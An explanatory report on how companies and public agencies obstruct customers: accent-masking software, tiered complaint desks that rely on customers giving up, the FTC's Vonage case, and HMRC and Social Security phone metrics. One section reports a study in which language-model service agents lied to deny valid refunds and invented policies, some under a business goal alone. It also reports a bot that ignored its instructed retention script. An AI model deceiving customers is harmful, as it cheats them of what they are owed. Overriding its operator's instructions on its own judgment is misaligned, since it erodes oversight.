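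An alias gave agents little protection when callers guessed where they were. CorpWatch's *INDIA* describes Debalina Das, a 22-year-old on a computer help line in Hyderabad, whose American caller opened with racial and sexual slurs and asked what she could know about computers. In a 2004 survey by the Indian magazine Dataquest, which Asian-Nation cites, about a quarter of call-center workers named abusive calls as their main source of stress. Some of the anger came from Americans who blamed Indian workers for lost jobs.

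The effect on callers is harder to measure, because those who were successfully deceived didn't know to complain. A caller who believed the story may have been more relaxed and easier to help, though the agent still followed the same script. The caller also lost the chance to decide whether to discuss a bank account with someone in another country, which some customers minded.

Companies also became more secretive about offshoring. Whitaker and colleagues had trouble finding news of it after 2006, and they cite other researchers who believe companies began withholding this information around 2007 because customers had reacted badly. The study of offshoring and satisfaction therefore ends just as the practice was becoming established.

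### Software that changes the accent

Sanas sells software that changes a worker's pronunciation during a call, so sounding more American no longer takes months of practice. Shawn Zhang, one of the company's founders, explained how it works in Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*. The program runs on the worker's laptop, breaks speech into its smallest units of sound and replaces the pronunciation within about 200 milliseconds. It doesn't change the words or the pitch and character of the voice.

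CX Today's *Can You Understand Me Now?* reports that Zhang traces the idea to a friend at a call center in Nicaragua. The friend was solving customers' technical problems, but callers complained about how he sounded. The complaints went into his performance reviews and lowered his pay. If the story is accurate, his accent alone caused the dissatisfaction, but the story comes from a company that sells the remedy.

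Large employers have adopted accent-conversion software. Teleperformance, the world's biggest call-center operator, has been introducing Sanas's software for its Indian workers. The linguistics blog Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* quotes a press report in which Teleperformance's deputy chief executive, Thomas Mackenbrock, said the software raises satisfaction and cuts average handling time. Telus Digital, part of the Canadian phone company Telus, uses a rival product from Tomato.ai. In December 2026 another vendor, Krisp, appointed a manager to expand its business in the Philippines, where it offers accent conversion and live translation in 65 languages, according to Gadgets Magazine's *KRISP NAMES VIKRANT SINGH AS PHILIPPINES COUNTRY MANAGER* (2026).

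Zhang says Sanas's clients report shorter calls, fewer hang-ups and fewer requests for a different representative. Those results are plausible if callers had trouble understanding the workers, but he gave no figures and described no comparison group. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Canada, points out that people sometimes blame an accent when the problem is a bad phone line.

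Sanas also says the workers like the software. *What Agents Actually Think About Accent Translation Technology* (Periatt, 2026), which the company published, reports that over 97% of workers keep it on when given the choice. Relief from abuse could easily explain much of that. But a worker whose pay depends on customer ratings isn't choosing very freely, and Zhang acknowledges that some clients switch the software on for everyone.

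Customers seldom seem to get a choice. Teleperformance wouldn't tell Bloomberg which clients use the software, according to *Call centers are using AI for “accent translation”* in The Verge. In April 2026, Canadian telecommunications unions told a parliamentary committee that accent masking could mislead customers into thinking they were speaking to someone in Canada. Rogers and Bell, two of the country's three big phone companies, told Global News they don't use it. Telus Digital told Canadian HR Reporter that it doesn't currently use the tool on calls with Telus's own Canadian subscribers. It also promised to tell customers more clearly about AI in its calls, including tools that alter voices. But Telus also sells the tool to other businesses, as Reevely (2026) reported in The Logic, so the promise matters to many people who aren't Telus customers.

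In *Accentism for profit?*, Babel and Cardoso (2026) call the practice discriminatory toward the workers and a "morally dubious misrepresentation of identity" toward callers. Vendors compare it to noise cancellation, which few people consider deceptive. Both can make speech clearer, but changing a worker's accent can also mislead callers about where the worker is, because the accent was often their only clue.

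Zhou Koval suggests a recorded notice that the call uses voice processing, like the one about recording. It would cost almost nothing, and callers would still hear the clearer speech, but it wouldn't tell them which country they had reached. The FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, has asked for views on making phone and internet providers disclose the country. Canada's government held a wider consultation on AI transparency, which closed on September 23, 2026 (Telecompaper, *Canadian government consults on increasing AI transparency*).

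## Complaint and cancellation desks that tire customers out

A company may stop a human agent from giving refunds because the agent is new, or works for a contractor that the company doesn't trust with money. But the company may also have noticed that some customers stop asking for a refund when the agent can't give one. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) presents a mathematical model of when it is profitable for a company to rely on customers giving up.

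### How a payout cap saves money

The model has a company, its first-level human agents, its managers and a group of dissatisfied customers who want redress, such as a refund or replacement. A complaint goes through up to three steps:

1. The customer complains to a first-level agent, who can offer redress only up to a cap.
2. The customer either settles for that offer or asks for a manager. Asking for a manager has a hassle cost, which is the time, effort and annoyance of waiting, being transferred and explaining everything again.
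3. The manager, who has more authority, can pay more.

Dukes and Zhu treat this as a search problem, in which a person with one offer in hand decides whether a better one is worth the trouble of getting it. A stripped-down version of the customer's rule is to escalate only if

v − c > h

where v is what the manager would pay, c is the first-level agent's cap and h is the hassle cost in money. Customers with small claims settle for the capped offer, and the company keeps the difference. It doesn't have to lie to anyone or reject a valid claim. In an early version of the model, Dukes (2016), in *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, assumed that the company honors legitimate complaints and asked only how it could pay out the least while doing so.

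The researchers give a real example in *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), their account of the work for general readers. At an Indian call center for a seller of language-learning products, first-level agents could send a replacement or look up an order, but could not give refunds. They told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the American headquarters during business hours.

### A constructed example

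Suppose 100 customers complain about the same faulty service. First-level agents can pay up to $20, managers pay the customer's whole loss, and reaching a manager costs each customer $30 worth of time and annoyance.

| Loss per customer | Customers | Extra a manager would pay each | What they do | Total paid without a cap | Total paid with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 40 | $0 | Accept | $800 | $800 |
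| $40 | 30 | $20 | Give up | $1,200 | $600 |
| $60 | 20 | $40 | Escalate | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $100 | 10 | $80 | Escalate | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All | 100 | | | $4,200 | $3,600 |

The 30 customers who lost $40 give up, because getting another $20 would take $30 worth of hassle. The company saves $600, a seventh of its bill. Its customers lose $1,500 in total, since those who give up are $600 short and the 30 who escalate put up with $900 worth of hassle.

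People also differ in how much hassle they can bear. If reaching a manager cost one of the $60 customers $50 instead of $30, that customer would give up too. Dukes and Zhu infer that groups with higher hassle costs get less redress on average. They cite research in which women were more annoyed than men by bad service, and Black and Latino customers were less inclined to complain than college-educated whites. They also think older people find online complaint processes harder, which fits Delude's experiment with phone menus. None of this research compares what companies paid each group, so the unequal payouts are a prediction. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that a company whose customers rarely press their claims could also raise its prices or lower its quality.

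### When two tiers beat one

The hassle has to be large enough to put people off. If reaching a manager cost only $10 in the example, all 60 customers with losses above $20 would escalate, and the company would pay the full $4,200 plus the managers' wages. At a hassle cost of $50, the 20 customers who lost $60 would also give up, and the bill would fall to $2,800. Dukes also concluded that two tiers are profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. He found that companies do better to give first-level agents more authority over expensive products, probably because a $20 cap would stop hardly anyone who had lost $500.

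Competition matters because annoyed customers may leave. In the example, 60 customers either get too little or have to fight for what they are owed. If each is worth $100 in future profit, the company loses its whole $600 saving once six, or 10%, leave. A broadband company with no local rival runs little risk of that. In The Conversation, Dukes and Zhu argue that companies with few competitors are therefore more likely to use tiers, and that this is why internet providers, airlines and cable companies do so badly in surveys. Companies that depend on keeping customers for years have reason to loosen the cap, though Zhu expects them to recover the cost through higher prices.

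### Whether companies do this on purpose

The model shows that tiring customers out can be profitable, but not that companies do it or how often. Zhu told the Star Tribune that he and Dukes had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured companies' customer service themselves. In their own article, which makes the evidence sound somewhat stronger, they describe examining incentives at more than a dozen finance, technology and travel companies from 2015 and interviewing call-center managers, most of whom described at least two levels of agents. The interviews are decent evidence that payout caps exist, but they can't establish how many customers gave up or how much the companies saved as a result.

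The surveys cited in the research also leave it unclear whether companies frustrate customers deliberately. In a 2010 survey, a third of complaining customers had to call at least twice. In a 2017 survey, more than three-quarters of complainants were less than satisfied with how the company handled their complaint. Mere incompetence could produce the same results. According to the 2017 survey, businesses were also putting more than $300 billion in future sales at risk. If that is even roughly right, many companies would lose money by frustrating people deliberately. The Marketing Science Institute, which helped pay for the research, likewise notes in *Customer Frustration by Design?* that the practice can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits.

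Companies may also tire customers out through neglect. Amas Tenumah, a former customer-care consultant, told Fortune (2024) that most companies see no upside in spending on service after a sale. He compared service to trash collection, saying that nobody chooses a neighborhood for it but people may leave if it stops. A company that thinks this way will understaff its complaint desk and save on refunds without planning to.

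Companies also have legitimate reasons to use tiers. Training every agent to handle every problem would be expensive, so companies send simple cases to cheaper staff and save specialists for the rest. TechTarget, a trade publication, notes that this lets a support department take on more cases without hiring at the same rate. Some waiting is also unavoidable because complaints arrive at random.

Fraud control is a more complicated defense. Dukes and Zhu mention a retailer that makes customers bring in a laptop to prove that it is defective. That stops a liar, because the laptop will turn out to work. An hour on hold doesn't, since a liar who hopes for $100 has as much reason to wait as an honest customer who lost $100. The wait discourages small false claims, but also small honest ones just as much. A company worried about fraud should therefore want a step that tests the claim, since it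 gains little from just taking up the customer's time.

A company could find out what its payout cap does by raising it for a random half of its first-level agents. If the cap was preventing fraud, much of the extra money would go to people whose claims fail a later check. If it was making up for a lack of training, the agents with the higher cap would make more mistakes. But if the extra money went mostly to people with valid claims who would otherwise have given up, the cap was saving money at their expense. Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they can look at what the company pays its staff to do and whether it has closed a route that was both easier for customers and cheaper to run.

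### The case against Vonage

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, found evidence of both at Vonage, an internet phone company owned by Ericsson. Vonage's plans renewed automatically, so the company received another payment for each month that a customer failed to cancel. The details below come from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022). They are allegations, which Vonage settled without admitting or denying, but many quote the company's own e-mails and training materials.

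New Vonage customers could join on the website in minutes, at any hour, without speaking to anyone. From 2017 to 2022, customers could cancel only by talking on the phone to a "retention" agent, whose job was to change their minds. Vonage had let business customers cancel with an online form until early 2017, when it removed the form to reduce cancellations. Cost can't explain the removal, because a form is far cheaper to run than a phone line. Meanwhile, Vonage was advising its own business clients not to make people call about things they could do for themselves.

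Customers who wanted to cancel faced a series of obstacles:

- **Finding the number.** The main service line did not take cancellations. The line that did was hard to find on the website and kept shorter hours. If an agent on the main line transferred the call, the customer often waited in two queues.
- **Getting through.** Calls dropped or went from one department to another. One internal e-mail described customers as "sent in a circle". Managers told a senior vice president several times in 2016 about complaints of long waits.
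- **Starting by chat.** From September 2020, customers who paid less than $60 a month could not phone Vonage at all. They had to open an online chat, wait for an agent there, and then wait for that agent to call and transfer them or to book a callback.
- **Waiting for a callback.** Vonage promised callbacks within 24 to 48 hours, but many never came. If the customer missed one, Vonage sent an e-mail asking them to call again.
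- **Hearing the offers.** Retention agents had to ask probing questions, make at least two alternative offers and argue with customers who declined. Vonage disciplined agents who didn't.
- **Cancelling twice.** Business customers who moved their phone numbers to another carrier had to ask again once the move was complete, or the bills continued. One manager said this was mainly another chance to keep the account.

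Customers who got this far could also face a fee for leaving early, up to $120 on one home plan and as much as the whole remaining contract for a business. In its training materials, Vonage told sales agents not to mention the fee unless a customer asked. One business had never managed to use the service, but reluctantly agreed to try again after retention agents said leaving would cost $675.62. Vonage often kept charging customers after they canceled, then refunded only part of the money or none of it. The FTC alleged that unauthorized charges cost at least thousands of customers between tens and thousands of dollars each.

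One customer tried to cancel for nine months, and every call dropped after 15 or 20 minutes on hold. At $26.99 a month, the regular price of a home plan shown in the complaint, nine extra months would cost about $243.

Retention agents earned bonuses based on their "save rate", the share of cancelling customers they persuaded to stay. Some protected their rate by passing a determined customer to a supervisor instead of processing the cancellation. Vonage's staff called this "gaming the save rate". It was useless even by the company's own standards, since it annoyed the customer without saving the account.

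Some of the obstacles don't look deliberate. Some of the e-mails show employees struggling with faulty phone equipment and trying to get customers through to the right desk. But Vonage knew about these faults and kept the phone requirement. It had also been formally warned in 2009, when it signed an agreement with 32 states that covered difficult cancellations and charges after cancelling.

The FTC filed the case and the settlement together on November 3, 2022, after a 4–0 vote. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2022), Vonage agreed to pay $100 million, which the FTC planned to use for refunds. Vonage also had to get customers' express consent before charging them and provide a way to cancel that was easy to find and use. Customers who had joined online had to be able to cancel through the same website or app, and those who had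 joined by phone could cancel by phone, post or e-mail. The order banned "dark patterns", designs that impede or manipulate customers' choices. It made an exception for business contracts whose renewal terms the customer had negotiated.

Because Vonage settled, no court decided which of its practices were illegal. The law firm Kelley Drye points out in *The FTC's case against Vonage* that it is unclear whether each obstacle would have broken the law by itself. The case also gives no figure for how many people gave up. It does show that access to a person isn't enough to protect customers, because Vonage's agents made it harder to cancel and a web form would have served people better.

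### When the first tier is a bot

A 20-minute retention call with a human agent costs more than $10 at the 52 cents a minute that BBN's auditors used for agents' time. That is over a third of a month's fee on that $26.99 plan. A company whose agents argue with every departing customer soon spends much of what it gains, but a bot can keep arguing for much less money.

Companies could obstruct customers cheaply before bots existed, because leaving a caller on hold costs almost nothing. But callers know when they are on hold, whereas a customer who gets probing questions and two offers from a language-model agent may feel that the case is making progress. The agent can also give a false reason for refusing, tailored to the customer's situation.

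Bots had begun to take over the first tier before language-model agents arrived. Dukes and Zhu wrote in 2019 that companies increasingly used chatbots this way, and that some systems judged callers' anger from their tone and pace of speech and transferred those who seemed likely to leave. They gave no figures for how common this was. Transferring callers on this basis would reward whoever complains most loudly, and Alibaba's ratings suggest that waiting until customers are frustrated to transfer them is a poor way to please them.

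*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether chatbots will cheat customers to suit a company. The researchers had 18 language models act as service agents in simulated cases, including refunds, billing disputes and subscription cancellations. In 64 of the 112 cases, a written rule entitled the customer to what they were asking for. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The main results count only cases in which it answered correctly, so ignorance could not explain a false denial.

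Each model then handled the cases under different instructions. In one version, it had a private business goal that favored the company, such as keeping refunds down, but no instruction to deceive. In another, its instructions told it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. Averaged across all 18 models, bots lied in about a quarter of the cases with the business goal alone, and in about 69% when told to. Individual models differed enormously. These are some of the rates with the most suspicious simulated customers:

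| Model | Lied with a business goal only | Lied when told to deny the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

The middle column is more worrying for a company that means well. A manager who tells a bot to keep refund costs down, and intends nothing worse, could end up with a bot that invents rules. In the subscription cases, 95% of the lies across both versions involved a false policy, and 90% involved pressure on the customer. Unlike Dukes's company, which saved money while honoring valid claims, these bots denied them outright.

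Trusting customers did worst. Among the 11 models that lied fairly often, 58% of lies under the business goal alone succeeded against trusting customers, compared with 18% against suspicious ones. The customers were themselves software, and the researchers set their trust levels, so these percentages are weak evidence about real people. The simulated customers could also look up the policy and their own records, which many real customers can't easily do. The instructions to deceive came with a deceptive role and worked examples, which goes well beyond an ordinary retention script.

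Some bots refuse to follow retention scripts. In a test reported in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a first-level support bot could refund up to $500 and was instructed to go through a retention script, even with customers who had already turned down the alternatives. The customer wanted a refund on an $899 plan because a feature they had paid for didn't work. The bot checked the account, skipped the script and, because the refund exceeded its limit, opened a ticket for someone with more authority.

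This is only one transcript, and it is less reassuring because the bot took the script's aggressive wording for an outsider's attempt to manipulate it. It might well have followed the same instructions if they had been worded more politely. Customers can't rely on a bot's disobedience for protection, and companies presumably don't want bots that decide for themselves which instructions are genuine.

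These experiments don't show how many companies give their bots such instructions. Willing reports a "growing narrative" that companies train AI to say no, but the article gives no count, and its sponsor sells an alternative. More usefully, Willing says rigid automation makes people angriest when the company caused the problem, which is often when it owes them a refund.

A company can limit refunds without obstructing customers. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates a complaint desk where the bot is told to support customer retention, but also to treat any promise it makes as binding on the company. The bot may promise refunds and compensation only when the record supports them. An honest company could use much the same rules, provided its records are accurate and customers can challenge them.

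A very low refund cap is harder to justify for a bot than for a new employee. The bot can read the customer's record and the whole refund policy before it answers, so training costs are less of a reason for the cap. Some people will still try to talk a bot into paying them fraudulently, but a company can have a second program or a human check the claim in the background without taking any of the customer's time.

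## Tax and benefits phone lines that steered callers away from staff

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is wearing callers down, because companies don't publish how many they turn away. But public agencies have to open their records to auditors. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which collects Britain's taxes, and the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, both tried to move callers from staff to automated services. Neither has a competitor that unhappy callers could switch to.

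### Fewer calls, but nearly as much work

HMRC has tried to become a "digital-first" organization since at least 2012. The plan was for people with simple questions to use its website, app or chatbot, and for a smaller phone staff to deal with the rest. In 2021 it agreed to save £75 million a year on customer service by 2024-25, and a later government savings review roughly doubled that target. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examines how the plan worked out in *Customer service* (2024).

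People did go online. They used HMRC's online accounts and app 62 million times in 2016-17 and 199 million times in 2022-23. The phone lines still got worse:

| | 2019-20 | 2021-22 | 2022-23 | 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total calls (millions) | 45.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Human agent answered | 26.3 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| Recorded message deflected the caller | 11.0 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
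| Caller hung up in the queue | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Caller got a busy message | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Frontline staff (thousands) | 20.0 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 |

The call figures for 2023-24 are projections from the first 11 months. The average wait rose from five minutes in 2018-19 to nearly 23 minutes in 2023-24. HMRC also cut off anyone who had waited 70 minutes, which happened to 6,875 callers in 2022-23 and 43,690 in the first 11 months of 2023-24.

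Human agents answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but the average call took 21% longer, so the total time they spent on calls fell by only about 6% (0.78 × 1.21 ≈ 0.94). The National Audit Office suggests several possible reasons for the longer calls. Simple queries may have moved online, leaving harder ones for the phone lines, staff may have become less efficient, or people who finally got through may have saved up several questions. HMRC couldn't tell how much each contributed. If the shift of simple queries online explains even part of the longer calls, an organization that automates its easiest contacts should expect its workload to fall by less than its number of calls.

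The online services also had gaps. Of the people who had used both the phone and the website, 69% said they phoned because they couldn't resolve their problem online. HMRC's chatbot fully resolved 51% of the 53 routine tax queries the auditors put to it. HMRC had reported that 66% of the chatbot's users didn't ask for a human agent, which is a containment rate. The auditors chose their queries to be illustrative, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the test makes it hard to treat the 66% as a measure of success.

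### The helpline closures

For three months in summer 2023, HMRC closed its helpline for people who file their own tax returns, which freed 350 staff for other work. It gave the public two working days' notice. HMRC considered the trial a success because people still filed their returns and paid their taxes. But satisfaction fell during the closure, and organizations that help vulnerable taxpayers reported large increases in calls to their own lines. In its evaluation, HMRC left out the views of these organizations and didn't check whether people who had to manage without the helpline had filed accurate returns.

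The closure of another line is better evidence for the policy. Businesses were waiting 40 working days to register for value-added tax (VAT) when HMRC permanently closed its VAT registration line in May 2023. By September the average wait was 20 working days. A new computer system was also speeding up registration, so the closure may explain only part of the improvement. Still, callers who wanted to know when their registration would arrive were probably better off getting it a month sooner.

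In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close the tax-return helpline from April to September every year and open the VAT helpline on only five days a month. It expected this to free about 520 staff. Accountants and other groups objected that the online services couldn't handle many of the problems people phoned about, and HMRC dropped the plan the next day.

HMRC's budget for 2024-25 still required it to cut frontline staff by 14%, after a cut of 9% over the previous four years. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had cut services too aggressively while introducing digital replacements. It recommended that HMRC count on staff savings only after evidence showed that a digital service reduced demand.

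### How to meet a phone target without answering more calls

HMRC's main target for its phone lines is to answer 85% of "adviser attempts". A call counts as an attempt only if the caller has listened to the automated messages and chosen to speak to a person. The rate is therefore approximately

calls answered ÷ (calls answered + calls abandoned in the queue + busy messages)

For 2023-24 this gives 16.3 ÷ 24.2, or 67%. If the formula included the 12.3 million deflected calls, the rate would be 45%.

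HMRC could have reached 85% that year without answering any more calls, by deflecting another five million callers before they joined the queue. Its managers expected the reported figure to improve when they closed helplines, partly because fewer people would try to call and partly because the freed staff could answer other lines.

Deflection can help a caller who only needs a tax code and can find it in the app. At first, HMRC's recorded messages only mentioned the online services, and callers could stay on the line. Later, HMRC began ending some calls after the message. Only 28% of callers who heard a deflection message were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to a human agent. HMRC didn't know how many deflected callers went on to solve their problem.

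The published average wait was also incomplete. It covers only calls that a human agent answers, and timing starts after the automated messages end, as a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026) confirms. Those messages took about three minutes in winter 2023-24. When the National Audit Office included the time spent by callers who gave up in the queue, the 2022-23 average rose from 16 minutes 24 seconds to 20 minutes 28 seconds per answered call.

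### Failure demand

Someone who writes to HMRC about a refund and hears nothing for weeks may phone to ask what happened. A prompt reply would have prevented that call. John Seddon, a British management consultant, coined the term "failure demand" for contacts that arise only because an organization earlier failed to do something or to do it right. Answering these calls more cheaply saves some money, but fixing the original failure prevents them.

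HMRC estimated that failure demand caused 72% of its calls in 2023-24, up from 65% in 2018-19. It also estimated that callers could have dealt with 66% of calls online. These shares add up to 138%, so by HMRC's estimates at least 38% of calls were both the result of a failure and suitable for the website. The website might let these callers chase a late refund more quickly, but it would not fix the delay that made them call.

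The 72% should be read with care because HMRC defines failure broadly. The definition includes customers' own errors that led to a penalty, and people who ask about progress before HMRC has missed its deadline. The share can also rise without HMRC making more mistakes. Suppose 65 of every 100 calls come from failures and 35 are ordinary questions. If 10 of the ordinary questions move online, failures cause 65 of the remaining 90 calls, or 72%. HMRC expected the share to keep rising for this reason.

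HMRC had no target for reducing failure demand and no count of failure calls by cause, which would be more useful than the share. It did know that at least 13% of all calls came from people chasing progress, and that 9% reached the wrong team and had to be transferred. Chasing may be more common among tax professionals. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration* (2025) cites a study in which more than a third of contact attempts were about an existing enquiry.

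HMRC's new Child Benefit service suggests how an agency can reduce the need to phone. The team designed it around the complicated cases first, whereas HMRC had usually built its other digital services for the simplest cases first. The service also texts parents about the progress of their claims. In the most straightforward cases, the time from application to payment fell from about 20 days to three, so parents have much less reason to phone.

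### The charge of deliberate neglect

In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said HMRC had been "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in the hope of forcing people online. HMRC had answered 66.4% of attempts to reach a human agent in 2023-24. The committee also doubted that HMRC's digital services were as good as the department claimed. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarizes the committee's report in *HMRC accused of damaging trust in the tax system* (2025).

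*PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC's customer service approach* (Markson, 2025) reports that Jim Harra, then head of HMRC, called the criticism of its customer service "completely baseless" and blamed a tight budget and a growing number of taxpayers with more complex needs. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, replied by citing National Audit Office findings that HMRC had restricted phone service to manage its workload, ended calls after deflection messages, and closed or restricted four helplines partly to encourage people to use digital services.

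These findings show that HMRC deliberately made it harder to phone, but not that it wanted the lines it kept open to work badly. In 2023-24 it spent an extra £36 million on about 1,000 temporary customer service staff, and took £20 million of this from its transformation budget. It is unlikely to have done that if it wanted its phone service to fail. More likely, HMRC planned its budget around a fall in demand that didn't come, then closed lines to cope with the shortage.

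The fall in waiting times after HMRC got more money supports this. In May 2024 it received another £51 million for customer service and hired more human agents. *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the average wait that April was just over 28 minutes. The BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service* reports that, according to Harra, it had fallen by 17 minutes by January 2025.

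### HMRC's figures since the criticism

In 2025-26 HMRC met its phone target for the first time since 2017-18. It answered 85.1% of attempts to reach a human agent, up from 71.5% a year earlier, and the average wait fell from 18 minutes 38 seconds to 12 minutes 35 seconds, according to ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026). From April to July 2026, HMRC answered 88.4% of attempts, with an average wait of 11 minutes 5 seconds (HMRC, 2026).

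The number of answered calls changed much less. At the rate of those four months, human agents would answer about 17 million calls a year, only slightly more than in 2023-24. Callers would try to reach them about 19 million times, down from 24 million. These projections are rough because they leave out January, when tax returns are due and the lines are busiest. But they suggest that HMRC met its target mainly because fewer calls reached the queue.

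That could still be good for callers. Some may have found what they needed online. People often ring again when a call goes unanswered, and some no longer have to. But recorded messages may have turned some people away. HMRC counts 3.1 million of the 9.4 million calls it received in those months as "handled by automated systems", and includes them in a separate figure of 92.2% for "call attempts handled". Human agents answered 60% of all calls. The published figures don't show how many of the other callers got an answer.

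Customers' reports give some evidence of a real improvement. Satisfaction with the phone service averaged 57.3% from April to July 2026, up from 43.5% in 2023-24. But only 62.3% of phone customers said they had managed to do what they needed to that day. In a survey of 719 people, mostly tax professionals, HMRC scored 2.8 out of 10 for responsiveness in 2025-26, slightly lower than the year before. People with a grievance may have been more likely to take part, and tax professionals tend to bring harder cases, but there is little sign that faster answering solved this group's problems.

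HMRC refused the committee's request to bring back a target for waiting times. Dunton reports that it prefers to measure the share of call attempts it answers, because this reflects people who abandon their calls. That is a good reason not to rely on the average wait alone, since the average leaves out a caller who gives up after an hour. But HMRC could publish targets for both measures, along with the number of calls it deflects.

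HMRC is still under financial pressure. It must find £886 million of efficiency savings by 2028-29, about 15% of its planned spending and a larger share than any other department, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026).

### Social Security's seven-minute wait

Social Security moved its national phone line in August 2024 to a new system with a conversational bot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Callers can also use automated services to check a claim or replace a Medicare card. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025.

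In July 2025 the agency also announced that its average waiting time had fallen from 30 minutes in 2024 to six, as Moore (2025) describes in *Social Security Announces Service Improvements, But Questions Remain*. Martin O'Malley, a former commissioner of the agency, publicly doubted its figures. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an audit, and the agency's internal watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General, published it that December as *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

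The published measure is the "average speed of answer". In simplified form, it is

minutes spent on hold ÷ (callers who held for an employee + callers who received a callback)

If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. Someone who accepts the first offer is counted as waiting zero minutes, however long the callback takes. Someone who accepts a later offer is counted as waiting only for the time spent on hold. Over the year, 23.8 million callers received callbacks and 9.3 million stayed on hold until an employee answered, so most of the waits counted in the average were zero or close to it.

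| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average hold for callers who didn't take a callback | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long callers waited, on average, to speak to an employee. If only people who never took a callback spent time on hold, they made up about 37% of the callers employees served in September. Combining their 19-minute wait with the 62-minute wait of everyone else gives an average of about 46 minutes. The same calculation for January gives about two hours and 17 minutes. By this estimate, the average wait fell by roughly two-thirds, but in September it was still more than six times the published figure.

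Waiting for a callback is much less annoying than waiting on hold because people can do other things in the meantime, so the agency had a good reason to report hold time separately. But "average speed of answer" is a misleading name for hold time, and some callbacks never happened. The system tried each person three times, and the agency canceled any callbacks left at the end of the day instead of moving them to the next day.

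### Where the bot's calls went

The average wait covers only callers who asked for an employee, so it excludes calls that ended with the bot. Government Executive (2025) reported in August that some officials feared the agency had started counting the time callers took to reach the bot. The inspector general's recalculation doesn't suggest that the published average was calculated this way. The bot could still lower the average indirectly by taking people out of the queue.

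The bot's calls affected the number of "customers served" much more directly. That number rose by 65% to 68 million, of which automation accounted for about 35 million. Automated calls grew by more than the total, which implies that employees served several million fewer callers than the year before. The comparison is uncertain because the inspector general didn't check the 2024 figures, which came from a different phone system. Until April 2025, the agency also counted each automated response instead of each call, so a person who asked the bot two questions could be counted twice.

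About 25 million calls ended without any service because the caller hung up, missed the callback or never received one, or heard a busy message. The average wait also leaves out these calls, so its fall from 26 minutes to 20 in March 2025 doesn't show that service improved. The busy rate that month was 29.4%, compared with about 6% for the full year.

### The measures that disappeared

The agency briefly published most of this information on its website in 2025. In March it added 13 measures, including the average hold time for people who stayed in the queue and the average wait for a callback. In April it began showing current wait times, updated every two minutes. In July it removed everything except the average speed of answer, the number of customers served, the number and share of calls handled by automation, and the share of calls answered within certain times. It kept tracking other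 measures internally, including the callback wait.

Social Security commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its wait-time measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). A posted wait of two hours could help people decide whether to call now or try tomorrow, though it might well put some off. The agency could have explained that most people wouldn't spend that time on hold. Leadership turnover may also have contributed to the changes to the list of measures, since the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year.

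### The agency's case

Bisignano told Fox News that people had waited 40 minutes the previous year and now waited less than ten, and that the agency was handling twice as many calls. The average wait did reach 42 minutes in November 2023, but it had fallen to 12 minutes by September 2024, before he took over. It rose sharply that winter, and much of the later improvement reversed that rise. According to the audit, the number of callers served grew by 65% rather than doubling.

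The new phone system probably helped. It could hold many more callers in its queues before turning people away, and it let staff see problems as they arose. Between January and May 2025, the average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes to 12, even though the number of employees on the line fell by 9%. But demand was also falling after a surge that the agency attributed to a new law affecting more than three million beneficiaries.

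The next big drop seems more likely to have come from added staff. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the national line each day, an increase of about a quarter, and the average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in one month. Those employees couldn't serve visitors or do their other local work on the same days. Managers said they had seen no major problems in the local offices, but the inspector general didn't check.

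### What the audits could establish

The inspector general recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and found them accurate. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* presented this as a vindication, but correctly calculated figures can still give callers a poor idea of how long they will wait.

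The audit provides little evidence of whether the bot helped anyone. The inspector general didn't audit the new phone system and relied on interviews with the agency's own experts for information about the system's benefits. In a survey after their calls, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Only people who had spoken to an employee could take that survey, so it excluded the 35 million calls that ended in automation. The agency collected feedback on automated service through its website, but that feedback was mixed with comments on its other services.

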